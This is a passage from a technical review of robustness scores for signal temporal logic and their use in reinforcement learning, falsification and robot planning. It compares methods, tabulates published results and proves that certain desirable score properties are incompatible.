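Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Aksaray and colleagues divide the robot's space into cells. Each action moves the robot to a neighbouring cell, with probabilities that the program isn't given.

Their formulas have an outer "always" or "eventually" that spans the mission and an inner formula that spans a short time. For example, a robot may have to visit regions A and B every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission. The inner formula covers only 3 minutes, so a record of the last 3 minutes is enough to check it. They therefore replace the robot's current cell with the list of its last $\tau$ cells, where $\tau$ comes from the time span of the inner formula.

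The number of possible lists grows quickly with their length. With 100 cells and at most five possible next cells, there are up to $100\cdot5^3=12{,}500$ lists of length 4, but about $10^{22}$ of length 30. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same construction for time robustness, and has to lengthen the lists by as many steps as the time shift that time robustness measures.

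Memory alone does not make the problem suitable for Q-learning, because the score is a maximum or minimum over time and Q-learning maximises a sum. Aksaray and colleagues use the log-sum-exponential, the smooth maximum from the planning literature, and leave off the logarithm so that a sum remains. With $r_t$ for the inner formula's score on the latest window, the policy maximises

$$
\mathbb E\sum_t e^{\beta r_t}\ \text{ for "eventually"},\qquad -\,\mathbb E\sum_t e^{-\beta r_t}\ \text{ for "always"},
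$$

where $\beta$ is the sharpness. Each term is a reward for one step. To maximise the satisfaction probability instead of the expected score, they replace $r_t$ with 1 if the inner formula holds on the window and 0 if it doesn't.

At low sharpness, this also makes the score depend less on what has already happened. With $\beta=1$, the first drive in the table scores −1.73 and the second −0.65, so backing off after a near miss raises the score. With $\beta=10$, they score −0.00687 and −0.00674, which is almost no difference.

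Aksaray and colleagues derive performance bounds for the resulting policies and say that the policies can come close to the true optimum if $\beta$ is chosen well. The choice is delicate because removing the logarithm can change which policy has the higher average, even though it preserves the order of any two runs. Suppose one policy reaches its goal with a score of 0.5 every time, and another scores 1 half the time and −1 the other half. With $\beta=3$, and counting only the best moment of each run, the first policy's average reward is $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$ and the second's is about 10. The approximate reward favours the policy that fails half the time, although its expected score is 0. For "always", the negative exponents favour the reliable policy.

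### Probability or expected score

An earlier paper by the same group, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), compares the two objectives in two simulated robot navigation tasks. It reports that maximising the expected score did better on both measures than maximising the satisfaction probability. The difference must come from how quickly the program learns, since no policy can have a higher satisfaction probability than the one that truly maximises it. In their introduction, Jones and colleagues limit the advantage to some cases in which the program has fewer training episodes. After only a few runs, a program may not yet have had a success, but it can still learn from the score.

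They also prove that for "eventually" formulas, on certain systems, the policy that maximises the expected score also maximises the satisfaction probability. For this proof, they assume that each list of cells either always or never satisfies the inner formula.

Their other argument concerns requirements that no policy can meet. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so maximising that probability may return any policy, even a terrible one. Maximising the expected score still returns the policy that comes closest to meeting the requirement on average, which is an advantage for an engineer who doesn't know in advance whether the task is feasible.

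Later work has mostly studied the same question with different methods. Neural networks trained with general-purpose algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), have replaced the table. In 2020, Harish Venkataraman, Aksaray and Peter Seiler replaced the list of past cells with a few flags that record progress on each part of the formula, though this works only for formulas with at most two layers of temporal operators. Other programs use a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. The more recent methods also change the reward.

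### Leaving the past out of the score

Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025) address the near miss in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*. Their method is for model predictive control, where part of the trace is already in the past at each replanning. Their score, robustness-to-go, replaces every past margin with $+\infty$ if the predicate held and $-\infty$ if it failed, then applies the usual minimum and maximum. After the near miss in the table, the past margins of 4 and 0.5 both become $+\infty$, and the two continuations score 1 and 5. Ilyes and colleagues prove that the sign of the score still gives the right verdict for the whole run.

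The controller rewrites the formula after every observation, so it does not have to process the past again at each step. For example, "reach the goal within 20 seconds" becomes "reach the goal within 18 seconds" after two seconds without success, and the requirement is removed once the robot has arrived.

The method helps after a near miss but not after a violation. If an "always" requirement has already failed, every plan scores $-\infty$, so the score again does not favor plans that back off.

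In one task, a robot starts in a gap 0.2 m wide between two obstacles and has 20 seconds to reach a goal without touching the obstacles or a moving person. No run can score more than 0.1, because the start already limits it. When Ilyes and colleagues planned with the standard score, the robot came within 0.13 m of the person. With robustness-to-go it kept 0.79 m away. (These distances are presumably to the edge of the half-metre zone that the formula draws around the person, since a plan inside the zone would fail.) In a second task the robot had to stay inside a region that moved at random. They ran each planner 100 times per task:

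| Task | Score the planner maximises | Mean standard score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the person, reach the goal | Standard | −0.421 | 63% |
| | Robustness-to-go | −0.079 | 91% |
| Stay in the moving region | Standard | 0.341 | 76% |
| | Robustness-to-go | 0.601 | 99% |

The planner that ignored past margins got the higher standard score in both tasks, even though the standard score counts them.

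A mean score can reveal little about how the runs went. In the second row, the mean is negative although 91% of runs succeeded, because a success scores at most 0.1 and a failure can score far below zero. For the mean to be −0.079, the failed runs must have averaged between −0.9 and −1.9. Under the printed formula, touching an obstacle or the person lowers the score by at most 0.25, so some of the failed runs must have missed the goal by a wide margin. Ilyes and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to safety, but some of the increase may come from reaching the goal more often.

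In a simulation with a motionless person, the robot reached the goal region and then left it. Once the robot has arrived, the part of the formula about reaching the goal is true and contributes nothing more. Ilyes and colleagues defend this, arguing that no disturbance can undo a past success, so further effort would be wasted. An engineer who wants the robot to stay has to write that requirement into the formula.

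### Choosing the times first

A formula such as "reach A within 160 steps and reach B within 160 steps" doesn't specify exactly when to reach A or B, which makes it hard to reward individual steps. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) chooses the times first, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120. The task then becomes a list of subgoals with deadlines and a list of things to avoid.

Their policy receives the robot's state, the chosen times, a step counter, the number of subgoals completed and flags for any broken avoidance rules. At each step the reward includes half the margin of the current subgoal. Each completed subgoal adds 20, and completing all of them without breaking an avoidance rule adds another 20. Breaking a rule brings a penalty, which is 3 in most of the test systems. The reward includes the standard score only at the last step. PPO trains a network to predict future reward,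 and the program uses it to find good times by sampling mostly schedules with high predictions.

Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on five simulated systems, from a point moving in a plane to a four-legged robot with 29 dimensions. They trained every method seven times on each of ten tasks per system. The baselines included Aksaray and colleagues' 2016 method, which enlarges the state with a window of past states, as well as the flag method and a recurrent network rewarded with the standard score. From each starting point, every baseline made ten attempts and kept the one with the highest score, while TGPO made only one attempt. On the moving point, the 2016 method succeeded 84.11% of the time and TGPO 87.53%. TGPO succeeded 86.46% of the time on a drone and 61.57% on the four-legged robot, while most baselines stayed under 10% on both. When Meng and colleagues lengthened the moving-point tasks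 to as many as 1,000 steps, the success rates of the window, flag and recurrent methods fell sharply.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using the moving point:

| What the policy can remember | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step counter and flags | Score at the end | 11.73% |
| Step counter and flags | Score, penalty | 46.85% |
| Step counter and flags | Score, penalty, subgoal margin | 84.59% |
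| Step counter only | Score, penalty, subgoal margin | 47.51% |
| Nothing | Score, penalty, subgoal margin | 11.43% |
| Everything | Everything | 88.99% |

This is the best evidence that missing memory and a late reward are separate problems. The program in the first row has the memory but gets its reward only at the end, while the one in the fifth row gets a reward at every step but has no memory, and both fail almost nine times in ten. The subgoal margin produced the largest single gain, so the program still learns mainly from margins, but it gets them one subgoal at a time, without a minimum over the whole run.

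TGPO handles neither "or" nor requirements of the form "always, eventually". Meng and colleagues tested it on tasks with at most five time values to choose.

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, settle even more in advance. They begin with a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, built so that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward at time $t$ is

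$$k\big(r(t)-\|x_t-c(t)\|\big),$$

which is positive inside the tube, negative outside and largest at the centre. The policy needs only the current state and the time, because the tube already contains every decision that depends on the past. In one of their tasks, a spacecraft must pass through one of two regions on its way to the goal. The tube has to settle which one before training starts, so the learner only has to follow it.

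They tested this on a wheeled robot, a pole balanced on a cart and the spacecraft, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. On the spacecraft, an existing formula-based controller exceeded the 700 Nm limit on its control input, while the learned policy stayed within it. They compared their method with others by listing which features each supports. They reported trajectories instead of scores or satisfaction rates, so the experiments don't show how often the policies succeed.

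In the cart task, the cart briefly left the tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when the formula required it to be in a target region. Jagabathula and colleagues present the smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary, but acknowledge that in safety-critical settings even a short excursion could mean a collision. Their reward permits such excursions because it is summed over time and, for box-shaped tubes, over dimensions. With equal weights, the reward is still +0.1 when the cart is 0.1 outside its bounds and the pole is 0.2 inside its own.

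### Machines that track progress

A reward machine is a diagram of stages, with a reward for each move from one stage to the next. The current stage is part of the policy's input and serves as its memory. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, draw the diagram by hand and use STL formulas to decide when a move happens. A monitor computes the range in which the score of an unfinished run must lie, and the machine moves when that range passes a threshold. They use the score to detect events, while the designer chooses the rewards. They advise against using the running score of a long formula as the reward, because it gives little information until the run is nearly over.

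They compared their method with plain PPO in a grid world where the program must fetch a key and open a door, training each five times per grid size. On the largest grid, the mean reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without. Plain PPO's mean and standard deviation on the largest and smallest grids are exactly what one success in five runs would give. On the second-smallest grid, both methods reached 0.97. The machine seems to make training more reliable, and grid size matters less than one might think from the averages.

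Their second experiment contains a clear case of a policy that earns reward without doing the task. A cart must balance a pole, go to region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there for the rest of a 500-step episode. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart has reached A, and 10 in B. Some training runs produced a policy that reached A and stayed on the left, earning about 800 per episode. A policy that completes the task earns about 3,000, but the cart risks dropping the pole on the way to B.

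Gómez Ruiz and colleagues removed this behaviour with another formula:

$$\varphi_{\text{stuck}}=\Diamond_{[100,200]}\Box_{[0,300]}(x<0)$$

The condition holds if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some step between 100 and 200. A second machine ends the episode when that happens. With this machine, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The cart had exploited a hand-written reward, not an STL score, and the repair depended on someone noticing the bad policy and describing it.

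Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, derive the reward machine automatically by translating the formula into an alternating timed automaton, which is a state diagram with a clock. The automaton splits into copies wherever the formula contains an "and", and every copy must succeed. The policy's memory is a list of these copies and their clocks. This list is much shorter than the full history but can grow, so they cap it at 50 entries in their experiments.

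Bozkurt and colleagues convert the margin into a probability. Suppose the cart must be within 1 unit of position 4 and, whenever it leaves, must return within 1 second. At position 3.1 the margin is 0.1. In their example, assuming a small random error in the reading turns this margin into a 60% chance of being inside. The machine assigns 60% of its weight to "still inside" and divides the other 40% between a copy that continues to check for future departures and one that starts a one-second clock. The reward is proportional to the total weight in acceptable stages. This is close to weighting each margin by the chance that a disturbance exceeds it, although the designer chooses the size of the assumed error.

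They prove that a policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The guarantee is much weaker for lower totals. The reward is an average over the copies, so a run that fails in one copy still receives reward from the others.

The experiments use five simulated control tasks, including several robot arms. A position $x$ must rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. In the full version, it must also return to the region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. (The printed predicates for this region require $x\ge2$ and $x\le-2$ at once, presumably a sign error.) The baselines used either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as input or a recurrent network, and their reward at each step was the running STL score.

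On the simpler version, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines in four of the five environments. In the fifth, a robot arm, the baselines were competitive. When Bozkurt and colleagues added the 30-step rule, the baselines did much worse, while the machines stayed at or near the optimum. This is good evidence against one use of the score, which is to add up running scores as a reward. Maximising that sum does not maximise the final score, since an early dip lowers the reward at every later step.

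### Whether scores and success rates rise together

The mean score and the satisfaction rate rose together in both tasks of Ilyes and colleagues and in the simulations of Jones and colleagues. Bozkurt and colleagues also report generally higher scores for the method with the higher satisfaction rates. Much of this follows from soundness, because every failure that becomes a success tends to raise the mean. Testing whether the score measures anything beyond success requires comparing policies that succeed equally often.

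Bozkurt and colleagues made such a comparison by training a second version of their machine that used only the signs of the margins, not their sizes. On these tasks, the satisfaction rates of the two versions generally differed little, but the version with margins typically reached higher scores, so its successful runs were safer. Its policy had a reason to go further past a threshold than it had to, because a move to an acceptable stage got full weight only when the position was at least 1 unit past the threshold. The highest possible score was 1.5, reached at the midpoint between the target's edge at 3 and the safety limit at 6.

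Bozkurt and colleagues set negative scores to zero before averaging and smoothed their published curves with a filter that keeps the highest recent value. The first step hides how badly runs failed, and the second makes methods with fluctuating performance look better than they are. They trained policies to maximize the probability of satisfying the rule and used the mean score only for evaluation because, they argue, a policy could get a high expected score from a few excellent runs while often breaking the rule.

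## Properties that no single score can combine

The four views require different things of the score, from a safe bound on the slack to credit for partial progress. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) stated similar requirements as mathematical properties and proved that some of them are incompatible.

Only the rule for "and" needs studying, because the rules for "or", "always" and "eventually" follow from it once "not" changes the sign of the score. Below, $S(a_1,\dots,a_M)$ is the score of an "and" of $M$ requirements with margins $a_1,\dots,a_M$.

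| Property | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Soundness | $S$ is positive if every margin is positive and negative if any margin is negative |
| Idempotence and commutativity | $S(a,\dots,a)=a$, so repeating a requirement changes nothing, and neither does reordering the list |
| Weak smoothness | $S$ never jumps, and its slopes don't jump at points where one margin is strictly the smallest |
| Gain from partial progress ("shadow-lifting") | When all margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises $S$ |
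| Bounds | $S$ lies between the smallest and the largest margin |
| Scale-invariance | Multiplying every margin by the same positive number multiplies $S$ by that number |

The standard score, which is the minimum of the margins, lacks only the gain from partial progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas also say it is not weakly smooth, but it meets their own definition because wherever one margin is strictly the smallest, the score equals that margin. The plain average lacks only soundness.

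### Why full smoothness is out of reach

Their first result is that no score can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. The proof needs only two margins, $a$ and $b$.

For any fixed $b>0$, $S(a,b)$ goes from negative to positive as $a$ rises through zero, by soundness. Since $S$ is continuous, $S(0,b)=0$. Likewise, $S(a,0)=0$ for every positive $a$. Idempotence gives $S(0,0)=0$, so the score stays at 0 when only one margin rises from $(0,0)$, and both slopes there are zero. Near any point, a smooth function changes by roughly the sum of each slope times the change in that direction, so raising both margins from $(0,0)$ by a tiny $\varepsilon$ should change the score by much less than $\varepsilon$. But idempotence requires $S(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$, a contradiction.

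Each score in use lacks at least one of these properties. The minimum is not smooth, because it has a kink wherever the smallest margins tie. The log-sum-exponential minimum is smooth everywhere but lacks the other two, which is why two margins of 0.5 scored −0.19 at sharpness 1.

Away from zero, the properties do not conflict. If $S$ is smooth at a point where all $M$ margins are equal, raising every margin by $\varepsilon$ must raise the score by $\varepsilon$. By commutativity, each margin contributes equally to that increase, so the score has slope $1/M$ in each margin. A smooth score therefore rises when any one margin improves, while the minimum masks this progress because it has a kink where the margins are equal.

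### Why brackets start to matter

In logic, "p and (q and r)" means the same as "(p and q) and r", and the minimum gives both the same score. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that a score cannot have this property if it also rises with partial progress and is idempotent, meaning that two equal margins combine into that same margin. Suppose the grouping made no difference, and consider margins of $(1,\,1,\,1+\varepsilon)$ and $(1,\,1+\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon > 0$. Combining the two equal margins in each list reduces both lists to $(1,\,1+\varepsilon)$, so they get the same score. But the second list has a larger middle margin and is otherwise identical, so it should score higher.

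The plain average, for example, depends on how the values are grouped. The average of 1, 1 and 4 is 2, but averaging the two ones first and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2.5.

The argument used idempotence as well as partial progress, so giving up idempotence avoids the conflict. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) does this with an "and" that is associative and whose score rises with partial progress. Apart from a reversed sign convention, this "and" is the log-sum-exponential minimum. Stating a requirement twice then lowers the score by $\ln(2)/k$, where $k$ is the sharpness. At $k=5$ that is 0.14, and stating it ten times lowers the score by 0.46. Anyone who writes long specifications with overlapping clauses would have to watch for this.

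### How an improvement can lower the score

Varnai and Dimarogonas found a score with all six properties. Let $m$ be the smallest margin, and let $r_i=(a_i-m)/|m|$ measure how far each margin lies above it, relative to its size. Then

$$
S=\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\sum_i a_i\,e^{-\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}} & \text{if } m>0\\[10pt]
m\,\dfrac{\sum_i e^{-(1+\nu) r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}} & \text{if } m<0
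\end{cases}
$$

and $S=0$ if $m=0$. When every requirement holds, this is a weighted average in which margins far above the smallest count for almost nothing. The second branch does something similar but keeps the result negative. A larger $\nu$ brings the score closer to the minimum.

Take two requirements and hold the first margin at −1. As the second improves, the score behaves like this:

| Second margin | −1 | −0.5 | −0.12 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
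|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $\nu=1$ | −1 | −0.851 | −0.828 | −0.830 | −0.897 | −0.99995 |
| Score with $\nu=3$ | −1 | −0.928 | −0.961 | −0.970 | −0.998 | −1.000 |

The score rises, then falls almost to its starting value. With $\nu=1$, the decline begins at about −0.12, before the second requirement holds.

Any score with all six properties must behave this way. Let one margin be $a$, close to zero, and the other be 1. Since $S$ is never below the smallest margin, $S/a$ is at most 1 when $a$ is slightly negative and at least 1 when $a$ is slightly positive. Weak smoothness requires the slopes from the two sides to be equal, so the slope at zero is exactly 1, and $S(a,1)\approx a$ for tiny $a$. By scale-invariance, $S(-1,N)=N\cdot S(-1/N,\,1)$, which approaches $N\cdot(-1/N)=-1$ as $N$ grows. So the score is −1 at margins $(-1,-1)$, rises when the second margin first improves,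 and must fall back toward −1 as that margin keeps improving.

This is a serious defect in a safety score. With $\nu=1$, a drive with margins of −1 and −0.12 breaks both rules and scores −0.83. A drive with margins of −0.85 and 20 breaks only the first rule, and less badly, but scores −0.85. The second drive does better on both rules and gets the lower score, so a regulator who ranked vehicles this way would sometimes prefer one that is worse on every rule.

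The defect is unavoidable only if the score must be smooth where the verdict changes. A designer who gives up that smoothness can use the harmonic mean when every margin is positive, and otherwise the average of the margins with the positive ones set to 0, as in the failure branch of the arithmetic-geometric score. This combination has the other five properties and never falls when a margin rises. The two drives now score −0.56 and −0.43, in the right order. However, the slope jumps at zero. With two requirements, the slope for the worse margin goes from ½ just below zero to 2 just above it. This may cause problems for a gradient method, but it wouldn't matter to someone comparing two finished drives. The score still isn't a distance, since margins of 1 and 3 score 1.5.

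A larger $\nu$ shrinks both the defect and the benefit, as the second row of the table shows. As $\nu$ grows without bound, the score becomes the minimum, so brackets stop mattering and the gain from partial progress disappears. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, using Rocq, a proof checker like Isabelle. They compared the score with DL2, a scheme for training neural networks on logical constraints, and with four fuzzy logics, which grade truth from 0 to 1, and found that none had every property they wanted.

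### Raising a score by adding a rule

*Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) lists a further property that one might want, which is that if one requirement implies another, the stronger one should never score higher than the weaker. For example, "gap and speed are both within limits" implies "the gap is within limits", so the first should score no higher than the second on any drive that meets both rules.

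A score that is idempotent and increases with partial progress can rise when a rule is added. If the gap margin is 1, the gap rule alone scores 1. Adding a speed rule with a margin of 1 leaves the score at 1, by idempotence. If the speed margin is slightly above 1 instead, partial progress raises the score above 1, even though the drive is the same and the specification is stricter. With a plain average, adding a rule that the car passes with a margin of 3 doubles the score from 1 to 2.

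If adding a rule can raise the score, a manufacturer that wants a higher grade could add rules that its system passes easily. Under the minimum and the log-sum-exponential minimum, an extra rule never raises the score.

### Checking soundness piece by piece

Engineers often invent new scores, so a quick test for soundness is useful. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues provide one in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Like Akazaki and Hasuo, they split every score into a success part, which is never negative, and a failure part, which is never positive. Ten functions that compute and combine these parts then define a score.

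These functions must set a predicate's success part to zero unless its predicate function is positive. When a formula needs several things to hold at once, as with "and", the combined success part must be zero if any separate part is zero. The minimum and the product meet this condition, but the sum doesn't. When one success is enough, as with "eventually", the combined part must be zero if all the separate parts are zero, which holds for both the maximum and the sum. The failure parts follow the same rules with the roles swapped, because an "and" fails if any of its terms fails, while an "until" fails only if every candidate moment fails.

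Chen and colleagues prove by induction on the formula that any score meeting these conditions is sound. The theorem shows that the conditions are sufficient, although the abstract calls them necessary. A score that breaks one of them may therefore be unsound, but proving that it is requires a counterexample.

The cumulative score of Haghighi and colleagues, which adds up margins over time, is not sound, because it can be positive when a formula is false. Suppose a signal takes the values 1, 3 and −5 at three instants, and the formula says that it is *not* the case that "the signal is at least 0 until, within this window, it is at least 2". The "until" holds, because the signal reaches 3 at the second instant and was positive up to then, so the formula is false. But the cumulative score also adds up how far each instant falls short as the end of the "until", which gives 1 for the first instant,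 0 for the second and 7 for the third. The total failure is 8, and "not" turns it into a success of 8. The second instant satisfies the "until" and should cancel the other two failures, but in a sum it only contributes 0. The "until" also has a success part of 1, which "not" turns into a failure, so the whole formula scores $8-1=7$ although it is false. Chen and colleagues propose returning to the ordinary minimum and maximum for the failure part of "until", which restores soundness but loses the smoothness that was one of the score's advantages.

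The smooth version is also flawed because it replaces $\max(x,0)$ with a log-sum-exponential, which is positive for every $x$. At sharpness 10, for example, a predicate that fails by 0.05 still gets a success part of about 0.047.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, however. Chen and colleagues also tested a score that uses the minimum in every role. It meets all their conditions, but it was 0 every time during the search.

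### How much the choice matters for finding faults

They then compared eleven scores on falsification tasks, using the same search program for each. The tasks were to make a car exceed 100 mph with the throttle capped at 70%, to push an engine's air-fuel ratio out of its range, to land a projectile in a small forbidden area, and to steer a vehicle into an obstacle, first with a single turn and then with eleven separate steering commands. The search stopped after 500 simulations, or 1,000 on the last task. In *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, an early version of this work by Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, the program had solved the car and engine tasks within four simulations because it tries extreme inputs first. They switched that phase off on those two tasks for the new comparison.

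The table gives the number of simulations before the first violation for some of the scores:

| Score | Car | Engine | Projectile | One turn | Eleven commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| Standard, with smoothed predicates | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| Sum for "one is enough", minimum for "all" | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 365 |
| Sum and product | 397 | 63 | 359 | 53 | 560 |
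| Verdict only (a constant with the right sign) | 205 | 63 | 127 | 178 | 560 |
| Cumulative | none | none | none | none | none |

The first two rows are identical because the search program, Nelder–Mead, only compares scores, and the smoothed predicates keep the order of the margins when they turn each positive margin $x$ into $xe^{-1/x}$. The third row matches on most tasks because its score also uses the minimum for "always" on any run that passes. The agreement between these rows therefore does not show that searches are generally insensitive to the score. Searches using the cumulative score never found a violation, and its values stayed positive throughout, as expected from a score that can indicate success on a failing run.

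The product did poorly because multiplying many margins gives very large or very small numbers, sometimes close to the limits of what the computer can represent. A variant with smoothed predicates was smooth and sound in theory, so by the first impossibility result it cannot be idempotent. It also ran into numerical overflow.

Chen and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier comparison on nine requirements for a simulated automatic transmission, with ten attempts per requirement and at most 300 simulations per attempt. The sum-and-minimum score succeeded in 89 of the 90 attempts, the standard score in 87 and the verdict-only score in 79. Almost all the difference came from the hardest requirement, where they succeeded in 9, 8 and 0 attempts respectively. On one of the easier requirements, the verdict-only score needed 8.1 simulations on average, compared with 34.1 for the standard score.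 Chen and colleagues advise engineers to try several scores. That seems fair, though the results give little reason to replace the standard score as a first choice.

### How much partial progress helps a learner

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their own score on a simulated robot that moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1. The robot must visit two round regions of radius 0.2, one on either side of its starting point, at least once each in every 4-second window of a 10-second run. It must do so with a margin of at least 0.05 while using little energy. A learner can settle on a schedule that requires the robot to cross between the regions in one second, but it then fails the task because the robot would have to travel 1.11 in that time.

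The learning algorithm tries random variations of the current plan and moves towards the better ones. In some settings a feedback controller also nudged the robot towards a workable schedule. Varnai and Dimarogonas ran each setting 25 times and counted how often the learner found a feasible solution:

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% | 100% | 100% |
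| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

With Varnai and Dimarogonas's score, the learner satisfied the task 20 to 25% sooner than with the standard score, counting only successful runs. Without guidance, it succeeded in 15 of 25 runs with their score and 21 of 25 with the standard one. With so few runs that gap could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that credit for partial progress helps a learner find the right solution. Such credit may even pull the learner towards the impossible schedule faster. The experiment also provides little evidence about stronger credit, because it used $\nu=3$, where the score stays close to the minimum.

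The paper attributes the poor result of the arithmetic-geometric mean to the score's jump at zero and its generous reward for large margins. A programming error could also explain the result. The paper's formula for the failure branch uses the positive parts of the margins where the original uses the negative parts, so margins of −1 and 3 would score 1.5. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper lists the score as sound, but if the program contained the same error, the comparison would be worthless.

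*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) compared six scores on a simulated robot arm whose hand had to visit three regions in three time windows. An optimiser adjusted nine numbers, the durations and end positions of three movements. With Bayesian optimisation, 12.7% of the trials satisfied the whole task under the standard score, 20.0% under the arithmetic-geometric mean, 27.4% under the score of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and 29.9% under the smooth score of Gilpin and colleagues. With an evolutionary optimiser, the figures were 1.7%, 3.7%, 6.7% and 3.5%, in the same order. In an experiment of about 60 trials, 1.7% is one success and 6.7% is four, so the evolutionary results are weak evidence for ranking the scores. With both optimisers, the standard score had the lowest success rate of these four, on a task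 made entirely of "eventually" requirements.

Dhonthi and colleagues conclude that the score of Varnai and Dimarogonas suits such tasks because both optimisers found a solution with it, and that Gilpin and colleagues' score can be faster if someone tunes its sharpness. In their table of properties, they list the log-sum-exponential score as scale-invariant, but it is not, because its sharpness depends on the unit. They also list it as not rewarding partial progress, although it rises whenever any margin rises.

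### Steepness

A gain from partial progress only requires each slope to be positive, and a positive slope can be too small to learn from. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the example of a fuzzy logic that scores "and" by multiplying two truth values between 0 and 1. This logic has the property, but its slope for each value equals the other value. When both values are 0.1, both slopes are 0.1, so learning is slowest when both requirements are furthest from holding. Chevallier and colleagues report that Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan compared several such logics in 2024 and concluded that the size of the slopes mattered more for learning than other properties, including the gain from partial progress.

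The 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues point the same way. They trained image classifiers with a penalty for breaking a logical constraint, then used a verification program to try to prove that the constraint held for every image within a small distance of each test image. The figures are the mean share of test images with a completed proof, over five training runs:

| Constraint | Log-sum-exponential | Varnai and Dimarogonas | DL2 |
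|---|---|---|---|
| Never confuse clothing with footwear | 87.2% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| The true class scores highest | 46.0% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Of two opposite faces of a die, report exactly one | 14.7% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| The true class scores above a fixed threshold | 93.4% | 93.4% | 24.2% |

All three methods have a gain from partial progress, so this can't explain the differences between them. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the slopes of Varnai and Dimarogonas's score differ greatly from those of the true maximum (which plays the role of "and" under their reversed sign). The last row is the cleanest comparison because its constraint contains no "and" or "or". DL2 does badly there, and its penalty becomes flat as soon as the constraint holds, while the other two keep a slope on both sides of zero.

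These results come from small networks and varied widely between training runs. The 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2, and the two leading scores on the dice task are well within each other's range. The constraints also don't involve time. With a long "always", the slopes get even smaller, because any smooth, idempotent score has a slope of $1/M$ with respect to each of $M$ equal margins. Over 1,000 samples, widening the gap by 0.1 m at one instant raises the score by about 0.0001.

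## Whether margins in different units can be compared

Two drives both satisfy the car's requirement of a gap of at least 10 m and a speed of at most 30 m/s. Drive D has 2 m of gap and 3 m/s of speed to spare throughout, and drive E has 4 m and 1.5 m/s. The standard score is the smaller of the two margins, so it depends on the unit in which the engineer records speed:

| Unit of speed | D's margins | D's score | E's margins | E's score |
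|---|---|---|---|---|
| m/s | 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| km/h | 2 and 10.8 | 2 | 4 and 5.4 | 4 |

Car D scores higher when speed is measured in metres per second, and car E scores higher when it is measured in kilometres per hour, although neither car's behaviour changes. Engineers call this the scale problem.

### What a change of unit leaves alone

Changing a unit multiplies a margin by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged. The soundness proof relied only on the signs of the margins, so the verdict is the same in every unit. An engineer who only wants to know whether a drive complied can ignore the scale problem.

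The ranking of two drives stays the same if the engineer multiplies every margin by the same positive number, because the scores change in proportion. It also stays the same in any units if one drive is at least as good in every margin at every moment. A drive with 4 m and 3 m/s to spare scores at least as high as both D and E in any unit, because raising a margin never lowers a minimum or maximum. The choice of units can affect the ranking only when one drive is better on one quantity and worse on another.

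*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) describes the same pattern in grading how close a statement comes to the truth. Changing the scale of a single quantity cannot reverse an ordering by size of error, but when a grade combines several properties, changing their relative scales can reverse the ordering.

Whether D or E scores higher depends on $\lambda$, the number of metres of spare gap that count as much as 1 m/s of spare speed. D scores $\min(2,3\lambda)$ and E scores $\min(4,1.5\lambda)$. Both equal 2 at $\lambda=4/3$, and D scores higher below that value and E above it. Measuring speed in metres per second sets $\lambda=1$, which favours D, while kilometres per hour sets $\lambda=3.6$, which favours E.

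### Robots, engines and stored values

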